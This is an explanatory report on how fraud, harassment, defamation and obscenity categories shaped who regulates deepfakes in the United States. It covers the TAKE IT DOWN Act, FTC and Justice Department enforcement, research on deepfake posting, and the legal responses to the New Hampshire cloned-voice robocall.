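# How existing crime categories decided who regulates AI harms

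## Synthetic media, legal categories and path dependence

Synthetic media means images, audio, video and text that artificial intelligence (AI) has generated or altered. The best-known kind is the deepfake, which shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. When deepfakes appeared in late 2017, almost no laws had been written for them. Most lawmakers and officials treated them as a new means of committing old wrongs: fraud, harassment, defamation and obscenity.

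Each of those wrongs is a legal category with its own elements (the facts someone must prove), enforcer and remedy, so choosing a label also means choosing who acts. If officials classify a sexual deepfake as obscenity, it goes to the police, but if they classify it as defamation, the victim has to find a lawyer and sue.

The same choice has yet to be made for autonomous agents, AI systems that pursue a goal through many actions without a human approving each one. Most existing crime categories depend on somebody's state of mind, but an agent can do harm that no human intended.

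### How deepfakes became a public issue

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user, u/deepfakes, who opened a forum of that name on 2 November 2017 for pornographic videos with the faces of female celebrities swapped in. Reddit removed the forum on 7 February 2018, but the source code for the face swaps was posted on GitHub, a site for sharing software, where volunteers improved it. By 2019, some websites sold custom fakes for as little as $2.99. DeepNude, a nudification tool (software that turns a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude), appeared in June of that year. Its makers withdrew it within days, but copies kept circulating.

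This history comes from *The State of Deepfakes*, a 2019 report by Ajder, Patrini and colleagues at the Amsterdam security firm Deeptrace. It also contains the best early count of deepfake videos. In June and July 2019 they found 14,678 online, up from 7,964 the previous December, and 96% were pornographic. Every person they identified in the videos on the five largest deepfake pornography sites was a woman, while most of the subjects on the YouTube channels they examined were men.

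Deeptrace's figure of 96% for pornography's share of deepfake videos comes from an incomplete count. Deeptrace searched only English-language sources. It counted everything on the pornography sites, but on YouTube it counted only channels that mostly published deepfakes, because a keyword search returned too many videos *about* deepfakes. Even so, pornography would still make up most of the total unless Deeptrace missed more than twenty non-pornographic videos for each one it found. The more serious gap is that a count of public videos excludes cloned voices used in phone calls. Ajder and colleagues describe one suspected case from March 2019, in which the head of a British energy firm wired $243,000 after a call in what sounded like his German boss's voice, though nobody has produced evidence that the voice was synthetic.

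Public debate focused mostly on the rarer uses of deepfakes. Ajder complained to Tech Times (2019) that the argument was "all about the politics or fraud" while deepfake pornography was already hurting women. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) reviews the early research and news coverage and similarly concludes that most of it treated deepfakes as a threat to truth, democracy or privacy. Academic definitions have a similar emphasis. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) used a language model to classify 659 papers that define the term, and 94.7% of them describe deepfakes as deceptive. That figure is not quite at odds with Deeptrace's, because the paper classes sexual fakes as deceptive too, but this classification is the problem Mahr has in mind. A legal category that requires someone to be fooled will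 miss the harm done to the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, who received a flood of rape threats after a fake sexual video of her circulated in 2018, even though few people believed it was real.

### One video under four labels

*Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) was an early attempt to sort the problem by existing law, examining each category and agency to see which could reach a deepfake. The two American law professors had a first version online by July 2018, five months after Reddit closed the forum. Their article covers fraud, harassment and defamation, but their list of usable crimes omits obscenity, which mattered more in some other countries. The following outline summarizes US law on all four categories.

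| Category | What someone must prove | Whom or what it protects | Who enforces it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A scheme to get money or property through a material falsehood, with intent to defraud | People who part with money or property | Prosecutors; for deceptive business practices, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general, who generally need not prove intent | Prison, fines, repayment; in civil cases, court orders and penalties |
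| Harassment (here, federal cyberstalking) | Repeated conduct, intent to harass or intimidate, and serious distress or fear that resulted or was to be expected | The targeted person's safety and peace of mind | Police and prosecutors | Usually up to five years in prison, fines; separately, restraining orders |
| Defamation | A false statement of fact about a person that reached others and damaged the person's reputation, plus fault | Reputation | The victim, by private lawsuit | Damages |
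| Obscenity | By community standards the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest; it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way; it lacks serious value (*Miller v. California*, 1973) | Public morals | Police and prosecutors | Prison, fines, forfeiture of the material |

In a hypothetical case, a man makes an explicit video with the face and voice of the treasurer of a small charity. He posts it with a link where viewers can pay $20 for more, as though she were the seller. Over the next month, he emails it several times to her and her colleagues.

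If the case is treated as fraud, the victims are the customers, who paid because they thought they were buying from her. Any repayment goes to them, and she is a witness. A federal prosecutor could bring the case, or the FTC could sue over a deceptive sales practice. If it is treated as harassment, she is the victim. The repeated emails help to show a course of conduct, but the police must first take up her complaint, and the prosecutor must then show what the man intended.

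The only official involved in a defamation suit is the judge. The woman depicted has to identify the man responsible, pay a lawyer and persuade a court that viewers would take the video as fact. If she wins, she can collect only what he is able to pay. The suit may also alert people who had never heard of the video. Under obscenity law, a prosecutor again brings the case, and she has almost no role in it. The court would judge how explicit the video is, regardless of whether she consented or whether the video was fake.

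Small changes in the facts can make one label or another hard to apply. If the man adds a caption reading "AI-generated", fraud and defamation mostly no longer apply, because nobody is deceived. If he sends the video only once, the cyberstalking charge weakens. If he makes a plain nude picture, it is probably not obscene. The harm to her may be much the same in each case. She would most likely complain that he did it without her consent, but none of the four categories requires proof of that. A newer category, intimate-image abuse, covers making or sharing sexual images of a person, real or synthetic, without consent. Congress took it up in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025.

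### Fault and the platform shield

Mens rea is the state of mind that a crime requires, such as intent or recklessness. A prosecutor can prove that a man made and sent a fake but still lose because the statute also requires intent to harass and the jury thinks he meant it as a joke. Several states make it a crime to impersonate someone online, but only with intent to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud. State laws on deepfakes in elections also require intent, according to *Generative AI and Electoral Communications* (Chiacchiaro, 2025). *Destined to Deceive*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, proposes a standard of foreseeable harm for deepfakes instead. In a civil defamation suit, a private person may need to show only negligence, while a politician must show that the maker knew the fake was false or recklessly disregarded the possibility.

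Section 230, a US provision passed in 1996, shields online services from liability for what others post by forbidding courts to treat them as the publisher or speaker of that content. A companion clause protects websites that remove offensive material in good faith. Section 230 does not block federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims. In the invented case, then, the treasurer could sue the man for defamation but not the website that hosted his video, even if the website ignored her letters. Chesney and Citron wanted Congress to limit the shield to services that take "reasonable steps" against illegal use.

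### What Chesney and Citron found

They found that existing law offers limited remedies. Among civil claims, they thought defamation the most useful, along with the related claims of false light (recklessly creating a harmful false impression of someone) and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The right of publicity, which covers commercial use of a person's likeness, fails in most cases because the makers of harmful fakes seldom profit from them. Privacy law also helps little, because a face in a public photograph is not a private fact and swapping it into a video intrudes on no private place.

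Criminal law could reach some people whom lawsuits cannot, but state and local police often lack the training to pursue online abuse. Federal prosecutors do better, though Chesney and Citron doubted they could take on many more cases.

They then considered three federal agencies. The FTC can act against deceptive commerce, but David Vladeck, a former head of its consumer protection bureau, had already doubted that this power covers fake news, whose makers want people to believe something rather than buy something. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had authority over radio and television, but it seemed to have neither jurisdiction over social media content nor much interest in it. The Federal Election Commission regulated campaign money and disclosure, but did not police the truth of what campaigns said.

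Chesney and Citron's forecasts were about the law as it stood in 2019, and Congress can change an agency's powers. The TAKE IT DOWN Act later gave the FTC a role in getting intimate images removed from websites, which is well outside the advertising cases they had in mind for the agency.

A drawback of sorting this way is that people who start with the available categories tend to describe each harm by the nearest one. In the abstract of *Reframing Deepfakes*, which Robinette reproduces, the legal scholar Jennifer Rothman instead divides fakes of people into unauthorized, authorized, deceptively authorized and fictional. Her main tests are whether the person agreed and whether the public is deceived. Under her scheme, an authorized fake can still be a problem because it may mislead everyone except the person in it, which none of the four older categories would show as directly.

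### When an early choice sticks

The claim that the first label matters is a claim about path dependence, the tendency of an early choice to persist because it makes later changes harder. If labels were easy to swap, the first one would hardly matter.

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, confines path dependence to processes in which each step in one direction makes another in that direction more likely. People often use the term more loosely, to mean only that history matters. Pierson illustrates the narrower meaning with an example from probability theory, an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Each time, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After *n* draws of which *r* were red, the chance that the next is red is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The first draw moves that chance from a half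 to either two thirds or one third. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, evenly split, a draw moves it by about a twentieth of a percentage point. The proportion of red balls always settles, but nobody can predict the value it settles at.

Pierson identifies four mechanisms that play the part of the extra ball in real institutions. He takes them from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technology, and all four apply to a regulator without much strain. Setting up is expensive, which discourages doing it again. Staff learn the job. Others adapt to the arrangement, as when platforms build a reporting channel to suit one agency's rules. People also back the body they expect to be in charge, which makes that outcome more likely.

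Economists have objected that lasting mistakes of this kind should be rare, because investors can profit by backing the better option early. Pierson replies that politics has much weaker ways of correcting them. Agencies seldom face competitors, politicians rarely look far past the next election, and the rules for changing laws favour the status quo. Those who hold authority can also use it to gain more.

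Mahoney (2000), in *Path dependence in historical sociology*, requires the early event to be contingent, meaning that prior conditions do not explain it, a condition Pierson's definition does not emphasise. Inertia then sustains what the event started. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), which quotes Mahoney's definitions at length, gives the example of the American interstate highways. The federal government favoured cars over trains in the 1950s, and a financially viable passenger railway has been hard to create ever since. Mahoney also counts chains of reaction as path dependence, where one event provokes the next, perhaps in the opposite direction. Pierson treats these separately, and his narrower usage is more helpful here because, under Mahoney's, a law that overturned an early label would be as much evidence for path dependence as a law that kept it.

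Together, the two accounts suggest looking for a choice that officials could have made differently, a process that then reinforced it, and great difficulty in reversing it. The reasons officials made the choice may differ from the reasons it lasted. Thelen credits this point to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe and notes that Mahoney distinguishes four mechanisms of survival, based on utility, function, power and legitimacy. For example, a ministry might become responsible for regulating deepfakes by accident and keep that responsibility because it has become powerful.

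### Owners, venues and gradual change

Path dependence explains persistence in general. Three other bodies of work are closer to the question of which agency ends up with a problem.

In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), the sociologist Joseph Gusfield asked why drink-driving deaths in the United States were blamed only on the drunk driver, when unsafe cars and the lack of other transport also contributed. He argued that some groups "own" a public problem, meaning that they have recognised authority to define it and act on it, and that other descriptions get little hearing. If prosecutors own the problem of sexual deepfakes, people will discuss offenders and sentences, whereas a consumer agency would more likely talk about the companies that sell the software.

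Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), examined how groups that control an issue lose that control. They argued that an issue's public image and its policy venue, the place where officials make binding decisions about it, support each other. American nuclear power stayed with a small circle of friendly officials while people saw it as progress. When people began to see it as a danger, opponents could take it to courts, state governments and other committees of Congress. So a group that dislikes the present venue has good reason to attack the issue's label first, though the officials in place can also defend that label. Capoccia, writing in *Comparative Political Studies*, argues that cultural categories built into institutions can help incumbents channel, delay or prevent change.

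Change can also come without open contest. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in their *Introduction* to a volume on institutional change, complain that scholars tend to understate how much has changed, or to treat every change as a minor adjustment that keeps the old system going. Two of their types of gradual change, layering and conversion, recur with synthetic media. Layering means adding new rules on top of old ones, which gradually alters the whole, according to the summary in *Characterising institutional change* (2011). Congress did this to Section 230 in 2018, when it kept the liability shield but added an exception for websites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. Conversion means using an existing rule or agency for a purpose it was not made for. For example, a woman who took the original photograph herself may be able to use copyright law to have a sexual fake removed.

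Both types make a case harder to judge. An agency may keep its powers on paper while its work changes completely, and a new statute may appear to break with the past but leave enforcement with the same people. Lawmakers can also create a new offence, as Congress did for hacking with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986.

### Three rival explanations

Rixen and Viola's *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* warns that scholars stretch the concept and so find path dependence too often. An early label's continued use is, by itself, weak evidence of path dependence, because something other than the early choice may have produced both the label and its survival. There are at least three alternative explanations of this kind, and under each of them the choice was never really open.

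Officials may have chosen the label that matched the most common harm. Nearly all the deepfakes that Deeptrace counted were sexual, which would be enough to explain a law on sexual offences. If this is right, countries with a similar mix of harms should have settled on similar labels, and labels should have changed when the mix did. Much of the early debate concerned elections and fraud even though the videos were overwhelmingly pornographic, which fits poorly with this explanation. But legislatures may not have followed the debate, and only the cases can show whether they did.

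Constitutional limits may have ruled out the alternatives to existing categories. Chesney and Citron thought a general ban on deepfakes would probably fail in the United States because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that falsity alone does not deprive speech of First Amendment protection. They thought categories such as fraud, defamation of private persons, true threats and incitement to imminent violence were safer. An American legislator who used an old category may therefore have been following legal advice rather than habit. This explanation is strong for the United States but should be weaker abroad. If a country with looser limits on speech regulation also kept an old label, something else must explain that choice.

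The last possible explanation is capacity, meaning that the agency that got the job was the only one able to do it. The poor record of local police on online abuse, which *Fake News and Real Damages* also notes, suggests that capacity was scarce. If capacity decided who regulated, authority should have moved once another body acquired the staff and powers, and no government should have passed over a capable agency because the legal label pointed to another. But agencies also acquire staff and expertise because they have been given a problem, so after a few years an agency chosen for its capacity looks much like one that got the job by chance and grew into it. Telling them apart takes evidence of who could have done the work before it was assigned.

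## Sexual deepfakes in the United States

Sexual deepfakes in the United States first came under state "revenge porn" laws, which most states had passed in the 2010s to punish people who shared real intimate pictures without consent. Local police and prosecutors therefore became responsible for dealing with deepfakes. In 2025 Congress gave part of that responsibility to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency.

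### Two state laws of 2019

Virginia made it a crime in 2014 to spread or sell nude pictures of another person without authorisation (Code § 18.2-386.2). An amendment effective July 2019 extended the offence to deepfakes by widening "another person" to include anyone whose image was used to make or alter a picture and who is recognisable in it. Prosecutors still had to prove malice and an intent "to coerce, harass, or intimidate", so a man who passed round a fake of a colleague because he found it funny would have a fair defence. The section is among Virginia's obscenity offences, although its intent requirement resembles harassment law.

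In the same year, California instead created a civil claim (Civil Code § 1708.86). The person depicted could sue anyone who made and shared a sexual fake and who knew, or should have known, that she had not consented. She had to find the defendant and bring the case herself, but she did not have to prove an intent to harass. A court could award her between $1,500 and $30,000 without proof of financial loss, and up to $150,000 if the defendant acted with malice. A disclaimer was no defence, so an "AI-generated" caption, which would defeat a defamation claim, did not protect the defendant.

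This contrast weakens the constitutional explanation for the choice of old categories. Both legislatures were bound by the First Amendment, but it did not determine who would enforce a narrow ban, and one chose the police while the other chose private lawsuits.

Criminal laws against sexual deepfakes spread to nearly every state. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) cites a count of 48 states with some law against intimate-image abuse by 2023. Massachusetts followed in 2024 and South Carolina in 2025, bringing the total to fifty. Not all of these laws cover deepfakes. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) finds criminal deepfake rules in "almost every state", with Ohio still an exception in September 2026. California added a deepfake crime in 2024, and a year later it let public prosecutors bring the civil claim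 too.

### The federal crime of publishing

The House passed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service divides the act into criminal prohibitions and new duties for platforms. The prohibitions took effect immediately. In a fairly pure example of layering, Congress added them to section 223 of the Communications Act of 1934, beside older provisions on obscene and harassing phone calls.

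The offence is to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online. For a fake of an adult, which the Act calls a "digital forgery", a prosecutor must prove four further things:

- The person did not consent to publication.
- The person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- The image is not a matter of public concern.
- The publication caused harm, including psychological harm, or the publisher intended it to.

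The maximum sentence is two years in prison. For images of minors it is three years, and the prosecutor must show an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone. Threatening to publish these images is also a crime. Courts must order restitution to the victim.

The offence now includes lack of consent, which none of the four older categories required anyone to prove. The last element matters almost as much, because actual harm is enough to satisfy it. In the invented case of the charity treasurer, the man could no longer avoid conviction by persuading a jury that he meant the video as a joke. A single upload would be enough for the offence, and the image could be a plain nude picture.

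The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover all sexual deepfakes. A fake counts only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish it from an authentic image. This excludes a crude cartoon, but the text does not settle whether a realistic video with a large "AI-generated" caption counts. Making a fake and keeping it on a phone is not an offence under the Act. The Act also does not let victims sue. In *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation urges the House to support the DEFIANCE Act, a separate bill that would let them do so.

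### The 48-hour duty and the FTC

In the second part of the Act, Congress gave websites and apps that count as "covered platforms" a year, until 19 May 2026, to set up a way for people to report intimate images of themselves published without their consent. The person must send a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement of good-faith belief that it is not consensual, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Email services and broadband providers are exempt.

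The FTC is responsible for enforcement. Section 5 of the FTC Act lets it act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefit to consumers or competition. Neither test mentions sex, privacy or consent, and the unfairness test is broad enough to cover many practices.

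The FTC had already applied section 5 of the FTC Act to revenge porn. In 2018 it sued the operators of MyEx.com, a website that posted intimate pictures with names and addresses and charged some victims to take them down. The FTC (2026) cited that case, *FTC v. Emp Media*, in its letter to nudification sites as an example of what section 5 forbids.

Congress wrote a removal duty partly so that the FTC could seek fines. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5, but it can seek civil penalties from a company that knowingly breaks a formal FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices. Congress therefore provided that a failure to "reasonably comply" with the removal duty counts as a breach of such a rule. The agency did not have to spend years writing one, and it can now ask a court for up to $53,088 per violation. Congress had used nearly the same wording for children's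 online privacy in 1998. Section 230 would have made it hard for victims to enforce a removal duty through ordinary lawsuits against platforms.

The FTC's capacity only partly explains why Congress chose it. Ready-made statutory wording probably mattered as much as the agency's expertise. The FTC had investigators, experience of suing websites and at least one close precedent, whereas the FCC had little authority over social media. But the FTC had no staff used to judging user posts at scale, and its jurisdiction usually covers only businesses, so Congress had to extend it to nonprofit organisations for this one duty. This looks like conversion, because a consumer-protection agency now handles a harm whose victims may never have been the platform's customers.

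### Enforcement since May 2026

In the week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok, X and Reddit, to remind them of the duty. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to submit them.

The next day the FTC (2026) announced warnings to 12 nudification sites, which it said appeared to have no removal process. The letters were not formal findings, but they gave each company 48 hours to contact the agency with a plan. Because penalties depend on knowledge, the letters also make it harder for the companies to plead ignorance. As JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026) noted, the FTC did not publicly name the companies, so outsiders cannot easily check how they responded.

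No FTC lawsuit under the Act had come to light by early December 2026. Most of the agency's visible work since May has been public education. *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026), published in September, explains how to complain once 48 hours have passed, and *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (FTC, 2026) is a December event for librarians. In October, the FTC (2026) did sue over a related harm, alleging that a company selling help against sextortion (blackmail with intimate images) misled customers about what it could do. This was an ordinary deception case in which the victims had paid for a service.

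Prosecutors have been more active. In April 2026 James Strahler, a man from Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Act. He had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He used real and fake images, calls and threats against several women, and also made sexual images of children. In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years.

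*First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reported that Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. Publishing a fake of an adult carries at most two years, so these older offences almost certainly account for most of his term, and its length is little guide to how the new offence is punished. But the Act gave prosecutors a charge specific to the fakes in a state that had none.

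By July there had been three successful prosecutions, each of a man who had targeted several women, according to a Court Watch review summarised in Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026). Court Watch doubted that the law would work as well against a single fake by a former boyfriend or a classmate. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the doubt is consistent with Chesney and Citron's 2019 expectation that federal prosecutors would not have time for many cases of this kind.

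Prosecutors have also gone after websites, which might have seemed like the FTC's job. In June the Justice Department seized two domains belonging to CFake, a site with deepfakes of celebrities and politicians. Prosecutors called it the first domain seizure under the Act. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on the site, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Police in Nice arrested a man they accused of being an administrator. In September Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg announced the seizure of 12 more sites with sexual images of 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*).

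Under federal law, victims can now report to two agencies. The Justice Department's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) directs people whose images have appeared online to an FBI reporting page, while complaints about platforms that are slow to remove images go to the FTC. State and local prosecutors keep their own powers, so the federal route supplements the one Virginia chose.

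### Tools that make images and host none

The 12 warnings, unlike the 15 reminders, raise the question of how a victim would find and report an image. Reddit hosts pictures that users post, so a victim can find one, report it and have it removed. But a nudification site may show a fake only to the person who uploaded the original photograph.

The Act's definition of a covered platform has two branches, and it is unclear whether such a site fits either. The first covers services that mainly provide a forum for users' content, and a private image generator fits that description poorly. The second covers services that regularly "publish, curate, host, or make available" intimate images without the subject's consent. The FTC could argue that a site makes a fake available when it gives the image to a customer. No court seems to have ruled on the point, and the FTC staff did not explain in the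 warning letter which branch they relied on.

Even if the FTC wins that argument, the duty would do little for most victims, because it begins only when the victim requests removal and says where the image is. A woman whose colleague ran her holiday photo through an app will seldom know that the fake exists until he shares it, and by then the copy that hurts her is elsewhere. The site can delete only its own copy, if it kept one. It could also add a reporting form, answer every request on time and still sell fakes. The duty makes much more sense for sites that display their users' results in a public gallery.

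The FTC's ordinary unfairness power is a better tool because it does not depend on anyone asking for removal. In its letter, the agency reserves the right to use that power. San Francisco took a similar approach in 2024, when it sued the operators of 16 "undressing" websites under California's unfair competition law. Minnesota went further and passed a ban on nudification technology itself. In July 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the ban under the First Amendment. Masnick (2026) thinks people should shun such apps but still called the Minnesota law "ridiculously overbroad". A removal duty avoids that dispute because it does not restrict the software.

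### Did the law reduce sexual deepfakes?

Princeton researchers Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro looked for an early deterrent effect. The House passed the Act on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider dropped it. Nobody has confirmed that the vote caused the closure. The researchers treated the vote and the closure as a single shock and studied what happened next on the message board 4chan and two sexual forums that they call Website A and Website B.

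The researchers collected weekly counts of posts from November 2024 to September 2025. For each deepfake section, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other pornographic sections on the same site. They chose the weights so that the average closely followed the deepfake section before the shock. If *Y* is the number of posts in the deepfake section in a given week, and *Y*ⱼ is the number in another section *j* with weight *w*ⱼ, the estimated effect is *Y* − Σ*w*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ. A law that deterred people from posting should have made this effect negative.

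To judge whether a gap was unusual, they repeated the exercise for every other section as though it had received the shock. If the section that did receive it diverges the most of all 27, the *p*-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly gap after the shock | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 0.037 |
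| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 0.100 |

The 4chan result could not have had a *p*-value below 0.1, because only ten sections were available for comparison. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also read the text of 1,000 opening posts from that board and classified 86.1% as requests for sexual fakes. Most seemed to concern private individuals, whom posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

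The figures are good evidence that the vote and the closure did not cause a general fall in activity. They are weaker evidence that activity moved from MrDeepfakes to the other sites, because the researchers counted posts rather than following individual users. Website A began to diverge in mid-March, six weeks before the vote and around the time of a British compliance deadline. 4chan was offline for eleven days in April. Image generators also kept improving in 2025, which would increase posting in AI sections but not in older genres, regardless of the vote. On Website B, the "AI-generated" section grew faster than its control while "Fakes" did not, which is roughly what better software would produce.

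The timing also limits what the study can show about the FTC. The data end almost eight months before the removal duty took effect, so the researchers could test only the effects of the law's announcement and of a few months of a criminal ban under which nobody had yet been convicted. They found no sign of takedowns on the three sites, which were not yet subject to a federal removal deadline. Repeating the study with data from after May 2026 would be far more informative.

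### Rapid removal and free speech

Critics of the Act mostly accept its criminal ban but object to its 48-hour removal deadline. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) calls intimate-image abuse a serious and gendered harm, but also calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Critics argue that the Act gives platforms an incentive to remove images without careful review. A platform that leaves up an image after a valid request risks a penalty of up to $53,088, while one that removes lawful material in good faith has immunity. If a moderator thinks a request has a one in a hundred chance of being valid, and the FTC would seek the maximum penalty, the expected cost of leaving the image up is about $531, while removing it costs almost nothing. The real figure is lower because the FTC will not pursue every case, but it would have to be much lower for careful review to be worth its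 cost.

The Act has few safeguards against wrongful removal. Unlike US copyright law, which has a similar notice system, it neither lets the person who posted the material contest a removal nor makes knowingly false notices a ground for damages. The crime has an exception for matters of public concern but the removal duty does not, so a platform may have to take down an image that nobody could be prosecuted for publishing. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CyberScoop that the fines show "just how much incentive" platforms have to remove whatever people report. Political control of the enforcer is another worry. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, saying nobody was treated worse online.

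Supporters answer that delay harms victims, because removing the original image does much less good once strangers have copied it. Senator Ted Cruz, who sponsored the bill, often told of a Texas girl whose classmates had made fake nudes of her in 2023, and said that Snapchat left the pictures up for months until his office intervened. Supporters can also point to the Act's limits. It covers only intimate images, so a politician could not validly request the removal of an unflattering but fully clothed picture. The complainant must also sign a statement, and the FTC can punish only a failure to comply "reasonably".

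That reply works better for images of clothed politicians than for lawful nudity. A moderator can see whether a picture is sexual but not whether the person in it agreed to publication, so adult performers are exposed to false complaints from rivals, stalkers or people who dislike their work. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years for a federal crime, welcomed the Act's criminal provision but warned that the removal provision could be misused. The Act does not require platforms to publish the number of removal requests they receive, grant or refuse, which makes it harder to find out how often they remove lawful images.

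## Voice cloning and election fakes in the United States

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters answered calls in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's advised them not to vote. Federal regulators, state prosecutors and some of the voters took legal action under laws that mostly predated voice cloning. Officials dealt with cloned voices in money scams separately, as fraud.

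### One recording, eight laws

Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's primary challenger Dean Phillips, wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. A street magician made the recording for $150 with software from ElevenLabs. Kramer then gave a calling firm a list of likely Democratic voters and told it which number to display. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he chose the number of a former state Democratic chair who was running a write-in campaign for Biden. By 7:12 that Sunday evening, the firm had placed 9,581 calls. Confused voters called the number back, and the former chair left dinner to deal with them.

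| Label | Law or rule | Who acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller ID fraud | Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 | FCC, against Kramer | $6 million fine |
| Wrong caller ID rating | FCC call-authentication rule | FCC, against Lingo Telecom | $1 million settlement |
| Voter suppression | New Hampshire RSA 659:40 | State attorney general, against Kramer | Acquittal on 11 felony counts |
| Impersonating a candidate | New Hampshire RSA 666:7-a | State attorney general, against Kramer | Acquittal on 11 misdemeanour counts |
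| Voter intimidation | Voting Rights Act of 1965 | League of Women Voters and three voters, against Kramer | Default judgment and injunction |
| Illegal robocall | Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 | The same plaintiffs | Default judgment; $1,500 per voter |
| Unidentified and misattributed political call | New Hampshire RSA 664:14-a and 664:14-b | The same plaintiffs | Default judgment; $6,000 per voter |

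### Cloned voices under a 1991 telephone law

The FCC had started work on cloned voices before Kramer's call, opening an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023. On 16 January 2024, five days before the call, 26 state attorneys general urged it to treat any AI-generated human voice as "artificial". The call gave the commissioners a vivid example and may have hurried them, but they had already decided to use telephone law.

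The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) forbids calling a home with "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand or an exemption applies. Congress defined neither term. In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a ruling released on 8 February, the FCC applied them to AI in four steps:

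1. A cloned voice is "artificial" because no person is speaking the words. A federal appeals court had described the term in much the same way in 2023.
2. If the software plays a recorded message, the voice is "prerecorded" as well.
3. Software that talks with the listener does not count as a live caller. In 2020 the FCC had decided that a call made with recorded clips stays under the Act even if a human operator picks the clips, and it now extended that reasoning to AI.
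4. The Act's other requirements therefore apply too. The message must identify who is responsible for it, and a sales call must offer a way to opt out.

Nobody who commented on the inquiry opposed these conclusions. AI voices in robocalls remain legal if the caller follows the rules, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), although many headlines announced that the FCC had made them illegal. The rules require the recipient's consent for a dentist's truthful reminder in a synthetic voice as well as for a message that imitates the president.

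Because the TCPA applies regardless of a call's content, it is easier to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on political falsehoods. But it covers only telephones. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, said the New Hampshire case "involved a phone call—and that means this agency has a role". Had Kramer posted the same recording on social media, the FCC would have had no obvious power to act, much as Chesney and Citron had expected in 2019. The ruling also helped state attorneys general, who can sue under the TCPA.

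### The fines against Kramer and Lingo

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids knowingly displaying false caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. It did not use its AI ruling against him and, as Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) noted, accused neither him nor Lingo of breaking the TCPA.

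Under the caller ID law, intent to cheat or harm is enough, even if nobody relied on the lie and there was no scheme to get money or property. The FCC found that Kramer intended to cheat people of a vote, citing the imitation of Biden, the suggestion that voting in the primary would use up a vote needed in November, and the use of the former chair's number. It also found that he meant to harm the former chair, since he expected voters to call the number back.

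FCC staff verified 3,000 of the 9,581 calls. The agency set a base penalty of $1,000 for each verified call, then doubled it because the conduct was deliberate, harmful and egregious, for a total of $6 million. The legal maximum was $14,067 per call.

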